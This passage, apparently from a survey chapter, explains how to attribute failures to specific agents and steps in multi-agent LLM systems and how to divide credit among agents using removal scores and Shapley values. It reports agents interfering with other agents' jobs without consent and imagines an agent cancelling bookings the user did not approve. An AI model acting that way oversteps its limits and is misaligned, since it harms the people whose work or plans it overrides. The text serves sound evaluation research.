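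**Agents can interact well and still produce a bad outcome.** The Opus agents failed this way in the clinic, and the remedy was a clearer instruction about what to do with the facts. A warning can also reach the team and have no effect because nothing requires the team to act on it. Xie and colleagues tested a defence that detects false claims and stops them from spreading. Without the stopping step, only 3.1% of runs kept the false claim out of the final output, compared with 2.2% with no defence. A checker that finds a missing hotel night should therefore be able to hold back the supervisor's reply.

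**A bad interaction can accompany a good outcome.** In the shared-budget environment, agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, but the interference may not be the cause, since more active agents may both interfere more and finish more work. Even if it did help the group, some researchers lost jobs they had asked for. In a team serving one traveller, the hotel agent might cancel a flight to free money for a better room, so the evaluator should look for cancellation fees and actions the traveller did not approve. If there are none, and repairing the interaction does not improve success on harder trips, the interaction measure is probably not worth tracking.

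When the interaction and the outcome are both bad, the evaluator should still test whether one caused the other, even if the cause seems obvious. The evaluator should add the landing time to the supervisor's input and compare the results with unchanged reruns. If the success rate rises, the developer can require the flight agent to report the time. If it doesn't, the trips may be too hard, or the hotel agent may be unable to book a night that begins before the traveller lands. Poor communication would then be a symptom or a coincidence, and improving it would still leave travellers without rooms.

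## Finding the agent and step behind a failure

A paired run works well when the evaluator already suspects a particular message. But after an unexplained failure, the developer must first work out which of perhaps a hundred steps to change. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. A wrong attribution wastes effort. For example, a developer might rewrite the checker's instructions when the fault lies in the flight agent's search.

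### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the definition that most later work uses. A run is a series of steps, and one agent acts at each. Z is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose that agent i makes a mistake at step t, and that someone replaces that action with a correct one. Then:

*Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0*

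A mistake with Δ = 1 is a decisive error. If a run contains several, the definition selects the earliest, which has the smallest t.

The formula doesn't define what counts as a mistake. In the Copenhagen run, the supervisor didn't ask for the landing time in its first instruction, and the flight agent later failed to report it. The flight agent's failure looks decisive, but if the supervisor's omission was also a mistake, the supervisor made the decisive error because its mistake came first.

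Whether an error counts as decisive also depends on what happens after it is corrected. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions become correct too. Read literally, this makes almost any early slip decisive, because a team that makes no further mistakes will usually succeed. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the run continue from the corrected step. This is closer to what a developer can test, but agents can behave differently each time. A correction therefore changes the chance of success, and one successful re-run does not prove that the error was decisive.

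### Who&When, the first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also published Who&When, a set of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 teams. For 126 of the logs, an algorithm assembled a separate team for each task. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team that researchers designed by hand. The tasks are practical questions that need web searches, files and similar tools.

Three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each log. They divided the logs among themselves and marked the labels they were unsure of, 15% to 30% of each expert's total. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and reviewed one another's labels. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log.

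The labels are the experts' judgements of what a correction would have done, since nobody re-ran the teams to check. The guidelines also depart from the formal definition. When several agents made mistakes, the experts had to choose the agent whose mistake was most serious, even if it wasn't the earliest. They had to choose an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of asking GPT-4o which agent and step caused a failure. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step that looks wrong. In binary search, it judges which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains. The table averages each method's results over the two kinds of team, with and without the correct answer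 to the task.

| Method | Names the right agent | Names the right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The highest accuracies, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. The best step accuracy is less than three percentage points above random choice, and on the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero for all three methods.

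Naming the agent behind a failure is easier than naming the step, partly because it requires less precision. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

These methods may be more useful for analyzing many failures together than for explaining a single one. On the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as making the most decisive errors. However, this is one result from one team, and a method that tends to blame the web-browsing agent would also have got it right. A fair baseline for a particular team is therefore to always name the agent that fails most often.

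### What full traces and re-runs add

Chen and colleagues found that logs without the agents' inputs often obscure the source of a failure. In April 2026 they published their own collection, TraceElephant, in which each trace includes the agents' full inputs and comes with software for rerunning the system. It has 220 failed traces: 85 from automatically assembled teams, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single programming agent, so for its traces the "responsible agent" is a component such as the planner.

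Three people who had built such systems labelled the traces. Before they discussed their labels, their agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Even experienced developers with the full trace can therefore disagree about where a run went wrong. Chen and colleagues write that the annotators divided the traces among themselves in that round, so it is unclear how many traces these figures cover.

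Their best method that doesn't involve re-running gives GPT-4o the correct answer to the task and tools for looking up individual steps. They tested it on the same traces with different parts of the record removed.

| Evidence | Names the right agent | Names the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Full trace without the description of the task and team | 57% | 23% |
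| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and re-runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Chen and colleagues report that full traces, which include the inputs and the description, improve step accuracy by 76% and agent accuracy by 22% in relative terms. In percentage points, the gains are almost the same, at about 13 and 12. The relative gain is larger for step accuracy because it starts much lower.

Without a record of an agent's inputs, it is hard to tell at which step the agent made an error. Suppose the supervisor ordered one hotel night too few, and that it received the landing time at some point in the run. Its outputs may be enough to blame the supervisor, but only its inputs show whether it had the landing time when it ordered the room, or received it later and failed to correct the booking. The step at fault is the original order in the first case and the missed correction in the second.

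Re-running finds the correct step in only about six more of 220 traces. The method proposes up to three candidate steps, replays the run to each one and changes the agent's input to steer it away from the suspected error. It then checks only the next three steps. Chen and colleagues chose this short window because many of the failures came from faults in the system's design, which one correction might not overcome, and because longer windows add random variation. The re-runs therefore test whether the agents' behaviour improves over those three steps, but don't show whether the task would have succeeded.

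Early errors were particularly hard to find. Most of Magentic-One's failures began early, but the method located only 8% of errors early in a run, compared with 52% of late errors. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until a search fails many steps later, and the search then looks like the cause.

### A wrong date that two agents could have prevented

Who&When and TraceElephant also define the responsible step differently. Suppose the trip-booking team has a rule that nobody pays before the checker has confirmed the dates. One run goes like this:

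1. The supervisor tells the flight agent to hold seats for a flight out on Tuesday and back on Wednesday.
2. The flight agent holds a return seat for Thursday.
3. The supervisor asks the checker to compare the dates with the traveller's request.
4. The checker approves them.
5. The supervisor pays for the tickets, which are non-refundable.

The earliest-correctable-mistake rule names the flight agent at step 2. If it had held a seat for Wednesday, the trip would have gone well.

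TraceElephant's rule attributes a failure to the step where the team lost its last assigned chance to recover. The wrong seat was still easy to release at step 2, and the checker was supposed to catch the mistake, so under this rule the checker is responsible at step 4. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which they hold a verifier responsible for missing a fact that another agent invented two steps earlier.

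Their formal definition, which is slightly different again, selects the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Read strictly, it selects the supervisor's action at step 5, because the supervisor might still have noticed the word "Thursday" before paying. Their example makes sense only if we consider the agents' assigned duties as well as what could have happened.

The earliest-correctable-mistake rule is better for repairing the system. Correcting the flight agent's choice removes the error before other agents build on it, and still helps if the checker is unavailable or misses the next mistake. TraceElephant's rule is better for assessing whether each agent does its job. If an evaluator always blamed the agent that made the original error, a checker could approve every trip without ever being blamed.

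However, TraceElephant's rule would be a misleading measure of the flight agent's quality. When a developer adds a checker, the blame for every undetected wrong date moves from the flight agent to the checker, even though the flight agent hasn't improved. It is therefore best to record both where the error began and where it could have been caught but wasn't. The developer may still decide to improve the checker first, since it can also catch the hotel agent's mistakes.

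Other benchmarks use different definitions. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) describes one that looks for the earliest critical failure that an agent does not recover from. Another separately marks the decisive error, the point where recovery becomes impossible, and the first visible sign of trouble. A method that names the flight agent could therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on another, so accuracy figures from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

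### Tracing an error through the run

Two methods from autumn 2026 try to separate the decisive error from its consequences by working out how the steps depend on one another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, build a graph of these dependencies:

1. A language model reads the trace and lists every step that looks wrong, with reasons.
2. The model draws an arrow from one step to another if the first came earlier, the second would not have happened without it, and the first was enough to make the second likely.
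3. Using the graph, the whole trace and the correct answer to the task, the model proposes a decisive error.
4. A smaller model writes a corrected version of the steps. For each candidate step, it imagines a run in which all steps up to that point are correct and the later ones are unchanged, and predicts the final answer.
5. The candidate's score is the extra similarity between the predicted answer and the correct one that comes from correcting this step as well as those before it. The search moves along the arrows in both directions, each time to the neighbour with the highest score, and stops when no neighbour improves the answer.
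6. A model chooses the decisive error from the steps that this search collected.

In the wrong-date run, the graph would probably connect the flight agent's choice to the checker's approval and then to the payment. Correcting the flight agent's choice should make the predicted trip match the request, so the method would probably identify step 2. But the score measures how similar two texts are, and an itinerary that returns on Thursday reads almost the same as one that returns on Wednesday. The score might therefore hardly change, even though the correction turns a useless trip into a good one.

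In a harder example from Wang and colleagues, a team had to find the missing character in a short program. At step 8, the web agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language's commands. The supervisor passed them on unchecked at step 9, and another agent made up an answer at step 12. The method selected step 12 because it estimated that correcting step 8 or 9 would help but not fully solve the problem. When no single correction would make a run succeed, as can happen when two errors are each enough to cause failure, Wang and colleagues select the step whose correction would help most. This extension is reasonable, but it departs from the original definition, and the estimates come from a model that predicts how the corrected run would go.

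Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, pays more attention to how an error changes as it passes between agents. It has five stages:

1. It finds the step where the failure became visible, usually the final answer, and uses the request to work out what a successful answer needed.
2. It divides the run into subtasks and records which step produced each piece of information and which later steps used it.
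3. It follows these links back from the final answer to find everything that contributed to it. It then goes forward through the same steps and labels where an error arose, passed on, changed or disappeared. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents keep repeating the same work without progress.
4. It selects at most two candidates from the chain of errors and two from the loops.
5. A model judges whether repairing each candidate would have prevented the failure. If several repairs would, the model applies rules about responsibility, for example to decide between an agent that wrote a bad plan and one that carried it out.

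In the wrong-date example, the flight agent would make the original error by choosing the date, and the checker would pass it on by approving it. EMFA generally selects the earliest uncorrected error that affected later work, so it should identify the flight agent. The loop analysis matters for a different kind of failure, such as a hotel agent that repeats the same search until the run times out. Without it, EMFA's step accuracy fell from 50% to 33% on the automatically assembled teams but by less than two percentage points on Magentic-One.

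EMFA's last stage resembles a paired run, but it doesn't rerun the team. The responsibility rules may also help EMFA predict which agent an annotator would blame without improving its predictions of what a repair would do.

### The best results with recent models

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports the highest step accuracy found for recent models on all of Who&When. Its method starts from the final result and follows handoffs and repeated details, such as an identical number, back to earlier steps. It gives a model detailed records of those steps and a short overview of the rest, replacing repeated passages with references. The model names the agent and step responsible for the failure in a single call.

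The table compares the step accuracy reported by Wang and colleagues, Liao and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues. For the first two methods, the figures for all 184 logs are calculated from the results on the two parts.

| Method | Model | Correct answer supplied | Assembled teams (126 logs) | Magentic-One (58 logs) | All 184 logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCFA | Average of six models | Yes | 44.8% | 20.7% | 37.2% |
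| DCFA | DeepSeek-R1-671B | Yes | 53.2% | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | No | 50.0% | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| EMFA | Qwen3.5-397B | No | 39.7% | 29.3% | 36.4% |
| CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 54.8% | 29.3% | 46.7% |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 52.4% | 32.8% | 46.2% |

CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the right agent in 69.6% of the logs. EMFA with GPT-4o named the right agent in 74.1% of the Magentic-One logs and 66.7% of the other logs, or about 69% overall.

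CoLFA leads EMFA by only four logs, and it had access to the correct answers to the tasks, while EMFA did not. Luo and colleagues did not re-run EMFA, so it is unclear which method is better. They did re-run DCFA with two recent models and got 36% to 38% over all the logs, close to its original average. This suggests that developers should not expect DCFA to do as well as it did with DeepSeek-R1.

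Newer models do not always give better results, and the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Liao and colleagues found that EMFA did worse with all three newer open models they tried than with GPT-4o, perhaps because they had developed its instructions with GPT-4o. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole log and the original all-at-once prompt, it found the right step in only 2 of the 58 Magentic-One logs. With a different prompt that guided its reasoning, it found the right step in 17.

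An accuracy of 47% is a large improvement on 2025, but the method still names the wrong step more often than the right one. Some of these errors may come from the benchmark, since Chen and colleagues found that some Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed without the missing inputs. On those logs, a method can do little more than guess what the annotators chose. The 47% could also be too high, because the labels have been public since 2025 and recent models may have seen some of them in training.

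Failures in longer runs are much harder to locate. Luo and colleagues also tested CoLFA on the 1,140 traces of LongRCA, which average 156 steps, without giving it the correct answers. At best, it identified the exact step in 23.6% of the traces and the agent in 52.3%. It came within five steps of the labelled error in 36%.

### Planted errors are easier to find

Scores can be much higher on failures that researchers create deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. Its developers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. The labels have better causal support than an expert's opinion because the same task succeeded without the inserted error.

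In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a run by their words and letter sequences. It found the exact step for 90.9% of the planted errors in Who&When Pro but only 27.1% of the natural errors in TraceElephant. When Duan and colleagues removed the request and masked the words that carried its content, the program still found 86.8% of the planted errors, so its success on them does not seem to depend on understanding the task. The inserted steps probably differ from ordinary ones in style or structure.

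When Duan and colleagues tested the program on frameworks that were not in its training data, it found 49.0% of the planted errors. Always choosing the last step would have found 49.4%. A developer should therefore be cautious about a high score on planted errors, especially if their team of agents uses a framework that the program was not trained on.

A shortlist of steps is more reliable than a single answer. On 126 natural failures from Who&When, the program ranked the labelled step first in 37% of cases and in its top three in 78%. Those runs had about nine steps each, and three random picks would have included the labelled step 35% of the time. The shortlist would be less useful for a run with a hundred steps, but it could still save a developer some reading.

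### A procedure for one failed run

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that establishing why an agent failed requires restoring the run to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting it continue, because a transcript alone is not enough. They note that several methods already do this, but that none has a reported measurement of whether the restored run matches the original.

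*ReplayRCA* (2026) compares each correction with a control. The control restores the run to the same point but repeats the agent's original action:

*effect of a correction = success rate after the correction − success rate after the original action*

The control serves the same purpose as Paliskara and colleagues' unchanged reruns. For the wrong-date trip, the full procedure could be as follows:

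1. **Confirm the failure.** Check the airline's record, not just the supervisor's report, and run the same request again several times. If 19 of 20 new runs succeed, the failure may be a rare accident, and it may not be worth a repair.
2. **List the candidates.** Use a model's shortlist and read the trace around each suggestion. Add any earlier instruction that may have caused the error and any later check that should have caught it.
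3. **Re-run with one correction.** Restore the bookings, prices and messages to their state just before the candidate step, and verify that replaying the earlier steps gives the same results. Replace the one action and let the team finish without further help. The corrected action should use only information that the agent had at the time.
4. **Repeat.** Run each correction and its control about 20 times.
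5. **Report the uncertainty.** Give the number of successes, a confidence interval for each effect, and the rule that decides which step counts as responsible.

The state includes some things that are easy to miss, such as the run's position in a stream of random numbers. In one of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's tests, all 24 cases agreed with the live run once they had also restored that position. ReplayRCA's software repeats every earlier action and continues only if each result matches the original, which requires an environment that always responds the same way. A live airline site does not, so these re-runs also need the trial booking system.

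Suppose the re-runs give these invented results:

| Step | Correction | Successes after the correction | Successes after the original action | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's instruction | States the calendar date of the return | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 10 points (−18 to 36) |
| Flight agent's choice | Holds a seat for Wednesday | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 75 points (46 to 87) |
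| Checker's decision | Rejects the Thursday flight | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 70 points (41 to 84) |

The controls differ because they start at different points. When a control starts just after the supervisor's original instruction, the flight agent chooses again and sometimes picks the right day. When it starts just after the flight agent's original choice, the trip can succeed only if the checker or the supervisor notices the wrong date.

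Under the earliest-correctable-mistake rule, the flight agent is responsible because its choice is the earliest step with a clear effect. Under TraceElephant's rule, the checker is responsible because it made the last assigned check, and rejecting the flight would usually have saved the trip. The two effects are not shares of the blame, and they add up to more than 100 points because either correction can save the same trip.

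Stating the date in the supervisor's instruction may have made no difference, or it may have raised the success rate by as much as 36 points. The developer would need more runs of that comparison to know whether to change the instruction. The three comparisons in the table took 120 partial runs, which would cost at most about €36 at the team's median cost of €0.30 for a complete run.

This is too expensive to do for every failure, but a developer can use it on a sample of the most common or most harmful ones to check whether the cheaper methods identify the same steps. Wang and colleagues warn that automated explanations can mislead people about responsibility if nobody reviews them, and recommend using their method to assist human analysis. If none of the corrections clearly raises the success rate, the developer should report that rather than name the agent that looks most suspicious.

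## Dividing credit for a result among the agents

A developer may want to know how much each agent contributes to a result, for example to decide which one to improve, move to a cheaper model or remove. The re-runs of the wrong-date trip started from a mistake, but a successful trip may not contain one. A success rate of 90% is calculated over many runs, so it can't be traced to a step in one of them.

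Dividing the blame for a single failure in the same way is less useful. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) points out that a failed run scores 0, so the agents' credits must also add up to 0, and that the calculation may penalise an agent that tried to repair the mistake along with the one that made it. The paper proposes dividing the credit for successes and looking for the first error in failures. Neither method settles who is morally or legally to blame.

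### Removal scores and the Shapley value

Suppose an evaluator tests the trip-booking team on a varied set of trips, each time with some of the agents missing. The supervisor is always present but cannot book anything alone. The other agents can attempt a missing agent's job, usually badly. The invented success rates are as follows:

| Agents working with the supervisor | Success rate |
|---|---|
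| None | 0 |
| Flight agent | 0.30 |
| Hotel agent | 0.20 |
| Checker | 0.10 |
| Flight and hotel agents | 0.60 |
| Flight agent and checker | 0.40 |
| Hotel agent and checker | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.90 |

An agent's removal score, also called its leave-one-out score, is what the full team loses without it:

*removal score = success rate of the full team − success rate without the agent*

This gives 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 for the flight agent, 0.50 for the hotel agent and 0.30 for the checker. The scores add up to 1.40, which is more than the 0.90 to be divided. Many trips need several agents to succeed, and the removal scores count each of these trips once for every agent it needs.

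The Shapley value avoids this double counting. The evaluator starts with the supervisor, adds the other agents one at a time, and notes how much each raises the success rate when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average increase it brings over all possible orders.

| Order of joining | Flight agent adds | Hotel agent adds | Checker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, hotel, checker | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
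| Flight, checker, hotel | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Hotel, flight, checker | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Hotel, checker, flight | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Checker, flight, hotel | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Checker, hotel, flight | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.417** | **0.317** | **0.167** |

Each row adds up to 0.90, so the averages do too. The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same agents come first. If *n* agents share the credit and *v(S)* is the success rate with group *S*, then:

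*Shapley value of agent i = sum, over every group S of the other agents, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]*

Here |S| is the number of agents in the group, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those agents join before agent i. For the flight agent, the calculation is 1/3 × 0.30 + 1/6 × 0.40 + 1/6 × 0.30 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.417.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this rule in 1953. It is the only one with all four of these properties:

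- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the full team's result.
- **Symmetry:** two agents that add the same amount to every group get equal credit.
- **Null player:** an agent that adds nothing to any group gets no credit.
- **Additivity:** if a result is the sum of two parts, an agent's credit for the whole is the sum of its credits for the parts.

Additivity makes it easy to include costs. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) subtracts each agent's running cost from the team's result before dividing the result among the agents. If a successful trip is worth €10 to the developer and the checker costs €0.05 per trip, the checker's net credit is 0.167 × €10 − €0.05, or about €1.62.

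The two scores also differ when agents duplicate each other's work. Suppose a team has two identical flight agents and succeeds 90% of the time with at least one of them, but never without both. Each agent has a removal score of 0, because the other takes over, and a Shapley value of 0.45. *MeClear* (2026) proves that when several of an agent's stored memories each cause the same harm, removing any one of them changes nothing, while the Shapley value divides the harm equally among them. The same mathematics applies to agents.

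A developer who wants to know what would happen without one particular agent should still use the removal score. Dropping one of the two flight agents would not change the results, despite its value of 0.45, but dropping both because each has a removal score of 0 would make every trip fail.

### What it means for an agent to be absent

The evaluator can delete an agent, mask its messages or replace it with a weaker one, and the agent's credit depends on which method is used. Without its hotel agent, the trip-booking team succeeds 40% of the time, so the agent's removal score is 0.50. If the team succeeds 80% of the time with a small, cheap model in the same role, the score is 0.10. The first score measures the value of having a hotel agent at all, and the second measures the value of using this one instead of the cheaper one.

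Yang, Mallick and colleagues warn that replacing a specialist with a very weak substitute makes the specialist look too valuable, while a very strong substitute hides the specialist's contribution. They suggest replacing it with either an agent that does the minimum, such as a database agent that always returns an empty table, or a smaller model of the same kind.

An earlier benchmark shows how this choice affects the meaning of the results. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided credit among four parts of a single agent: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. The tasks included ordering tickets and planning trips. For each part, they used either the model under test or Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and they tested all 16 combinations. Each part's Shapley value measures the benefit of replacing the small model with the model under test in that part. An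 essential part could have a value near zero if the small model does it just as well.

An agent's removal score also depends on whether other agents take over its requests. Suppose a program sends half of all flight requests to agent A, which succeeds 80% of the time, and half to agent B, which succeeds 70% of the time, for an overall rate of 75%. If the evaluator removes A and counts its requests as failures, the rate falls to 35% and A's removal score is 40 points. If the program can send A's requests to B instead, the rate falls only to 70% and A's score is 5 points. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses the second kind of score, in which the program chooses again among the remaining agents, as a training signal.

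Yang, Mallick and colleagues propose replaying the recorded run up to the absent agent's first turn, then letting the remaining agents write new messages. This comes closer to what the developer would see after removing the agent. Keeping the other agents' messages fixed instead shows how much a particular result relied on what the absent agent wrote.

The evaluator must also decide which agents share the credit. If the supervisor counts as a fourth agent, and no trip succeeds without it, the Shapley values become 0.383 for the supervisor, 0.233 for the flight agent, 0.183 for the hotel agent and 0.100 for the checker. The checker's credit falls by 40%, although the team has not changed. The evaluator can reasonably leave the supervisor out if the developer does not intend to remove it, but should report beside the figures that it was left out.

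### How many combinations and runs

Removal scores require results from the full team and from the team with each agent removed in turn. The Shapley value requires results from every possible combination of agents, and each additional agent doubles the number of combinations.

| Agents sharing the credit | Combinations for removal scores | Combinations for Shapley values | Runs for Shapley values, at 100 per combination |
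|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 800 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | 12,800 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | about 105 million |

A hundred runs per combination is justified. With only 20, the 95% interval for the checker's value of 0.167 would be about 0.05 to 0.28. The flight and hotel agents would differ by 10 points, plus or minus 20, so the evaluator could not tell which contributes more. With 100 runs, the margin on that difference falls to about 9 points. The 800 runs would cost at most about €240, at the full team's median cost of €0.30 per run. Testing every combination on the same trips would probably make the comparison more precise.

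For larger teams, the evaluator can sample orders at random. Yang, Mallick and colleagues write that a few hundred orders are enough to rank agents reliably, though they report no experiment of their own. For ten agents, 300 orders would take about 3,000 runs instead of 102,400. But if each step in an order is run only once, an agent's measured contribution at that step must be −1, 0 or 1. The margin of error on the agent's average contribution could then be as large as 11 points, which may be too large to separate similar agents.

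The structure of some teams reduces the work of dividing credit. In *HiveMind*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a stock-trading team with three analysts, three agents that turn the analyses into bullish, bearish and neutral outlooks, and a trader. The team can trade only if it has the trader, at least one outlook agent and at least one analyst. Only 7 × 7 = 49 of the 128 combinations qualify, and the others count as zero. An analyst's report can also be reused in many combinations. Together, these two factors cut the number of model calls by more than 80%.

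The analysts' reports can be reused in this team because information flows only from the analysts to the trader. In the trip-booking team, the supervisor's instructions can depend on an earlier reply, so removing one agent may change what the others receive and write.

### Three proposals for dividing credit

Three proposals estimate credit in different ways and for different purposes. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for training a planner and its workers. Yang, Mallick and colleagues also want to train agents but have not yet tested their proposal. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) try to measure credit from a single trace.

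| Proposal | What it calculates | Main assumption | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | One removal score for each worker in a run | Masking a worker's output shows what it contributed | Whether training with the credits improves a team's answers |
| Yang, Mallick and colleagues | Shapley values for successes, the first error for failures | The substitutes are suitable and the judges reliable | None |
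| Jiang, Zhu and Zhu | Shapley values from the links between statements | A language model can tell which statements each part of the answer depends on | Agreement with exact Shapley values, and with the damage from planted errors |

### Credit as a training signal

SHARP masks one worker's output, keeps the rest of the run, and has the planner answer again. It then calculates:

*worker's credit = score of the original answer − score of the answer with that worker masked*

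The score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the credit is 1, 0 or −1. This credit is a removal score from a single run, although *Who Deserves the Reward?* calls it an approximation of the Shapley value. If two workers find the same fact, masking either one changes nothing, so both get zero. The planner's credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero, multiplied by a constant, so it cannot show that the planner did harm.

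In one example, the question is what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. With a browsing worker, the planner gives the correct answer, 92%. With the worker's output masked, it guesses 85%, so the worker's credit is 1. In its reasoning, the planner mentions that the tool's response was masked. Masking a worker's output is not quite the same as deleting the worker, because a planner that had never had a browsing worker might have approached the question differently.

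A second example, labelled harmful, shows how much the credit depends on the answer key. The question is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker explains that formal parties did not yet exist, and the planner bases its answer on that. When the worker is masked, the planner answers "Democratic-Republican", presumably the benchmark's answer. The worker therefore gets negative credit, although its account of the history is better.

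Training with these credits gave an average score of 32.6 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the best competing method, which gives every agent the same reward. The reported 14% gain is over the average of four other multi-agent methods; the gain over the best of them is about 6%. On one benchmark, MuSiQue, the score rose from 47.0 without the credits to 50.8 with them. The test set has only 200 questions, so this gain is seven or eight questions and could be partly luck. Training took almost twice as long per batch, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens.

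After training, 13.0% of the calls to workers had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit, which leaves about 83% with none. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that much of this work may be redundant or neutral. Some of it probably is, but a call also gets no credit if another worker found the same information or if the team would have answered wrongly with or without the call.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* does not compare its credits with exact Shapley values. Better answers after training don't show that the credits were right, because an inaccurate training signal can still be useful.

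*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses credit to let self-interested agents negotiate payments. In its example, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever so that another can gain 10 by escaping through a door. The Shapley value divides the net gain of 9 equally, giving each agent 4.5. But in the paper's formula for completed tasks, every term measures the effect of removing the agent from the full group, so the average is just the removal score. Under that formula, each agent could claim the whole 9, because neither can gain anything alone. An evaluator should therefore check what a method calculates before treating its output as a Shapley value.

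Yang, Mallick and colleagues go further by dividing each agent's credit among its messages. A judge labels a message +1 if it advances the agent's overall contribution, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it works against it. For an agent with *k* messages:

*message's share = 1/k + λ × (its label − the agent's average label)*

The weight λ controls how much the labels matter. If an agent has a credit of 0.30, λ is 0.2, and its three messages have the labels +1, 0 and −1, the messages get credits of 0.16, 0.10 and 0.04, which still add up to 0.30. A wrong label therefore misdirects credit only among that agent's messages.

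For failures, they suggest a binary search for the first point at which a judge considers the run off track. The search is reliable only if a run that goes off track stays off track. Otherwise, it can land on a point after a successful repair and miss an earlier error. This is a problem for their design because they explicitly want to reward repairs. Binary search also rarely found the decisive step in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

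### Credit as a measurement

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu avoid re-running the team. Their method works as follows:

1. It takes the items in a scoring guide that the final answer satisfied, along with their weights.
2. A language model traces each item back through the messages to the statements it depends on, and records which agent produced each link.
3. The method finds the smallest sets of agents whose links are enough to support the item. It discards any set that contains a smaller sufficient one.
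4. It divides the item's weight among the agents by calculating Shapley values from these sets.

Suppose the item "the hotel covers every night" depends on the flight agent's landing time and the hotel agent's booking. Those two agents each get half the credit. If the checker only repeats the flight agent's message, the checker gets none. If the checker looks up the landing time itself, either it or the flight agent could have supplied the fact, so the hotel agent gets two thirds of the credit and the other two get one sixth each.

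A trace shows what the agents used, but not what they would have done without it. If the flight agent had said nothing, the supervisor might have looked up the landing time itself. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu prove that their values equal ordinary Shapley values only under certain conditions, including that the trace shows everything relevant and the order of the work doesn't matter.

Their first experiment was designed to meet these conditions. Three agents worked separately on parts of 50 medical questions, and the system combined their answers. The new method ranked the agents much as exact Shapley values did, with a correlation of 0.81 (1 means the same order). The correlation was 0.58 for removal scores and 0.48 for a language model that judged the contributions directly. The new method needed about 14 model calls per question, while computing the exact values took 96.

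This is better evidence of accurate measurement than an improvement in training, but the test conditions were favourable because the three agents did not influence one another and the main analysis left out scoring items on which the judge was inconsistent. A recurring error was missing that either of two agents could have supported an item. This is a serious weakness, because Shapley values improve most on removal scores when agents duplicate work.

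The second experiment used four more complex teams, with 50 cases each. There were no exact values to compare with, so Jiang, Zhu and Zhu planted errors in each agent's output and measured how far the final score fell. The score tended to fall furthest for the agents with the most credit. The average correlation was 0.87 for medium and strong errors, 0.81 for removing the agent and 0.61 for weak errors. Each correlation covers only the agents in one kind of team, so it is probably imprecise.

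Some agents contribute little content but can ruin the result when they make mistakes. In the trip-booking team, a checker that can block payment may write none of the final answer. An evaluator should therefore measure both what an agent normally contributes and how much damage its errors can do.

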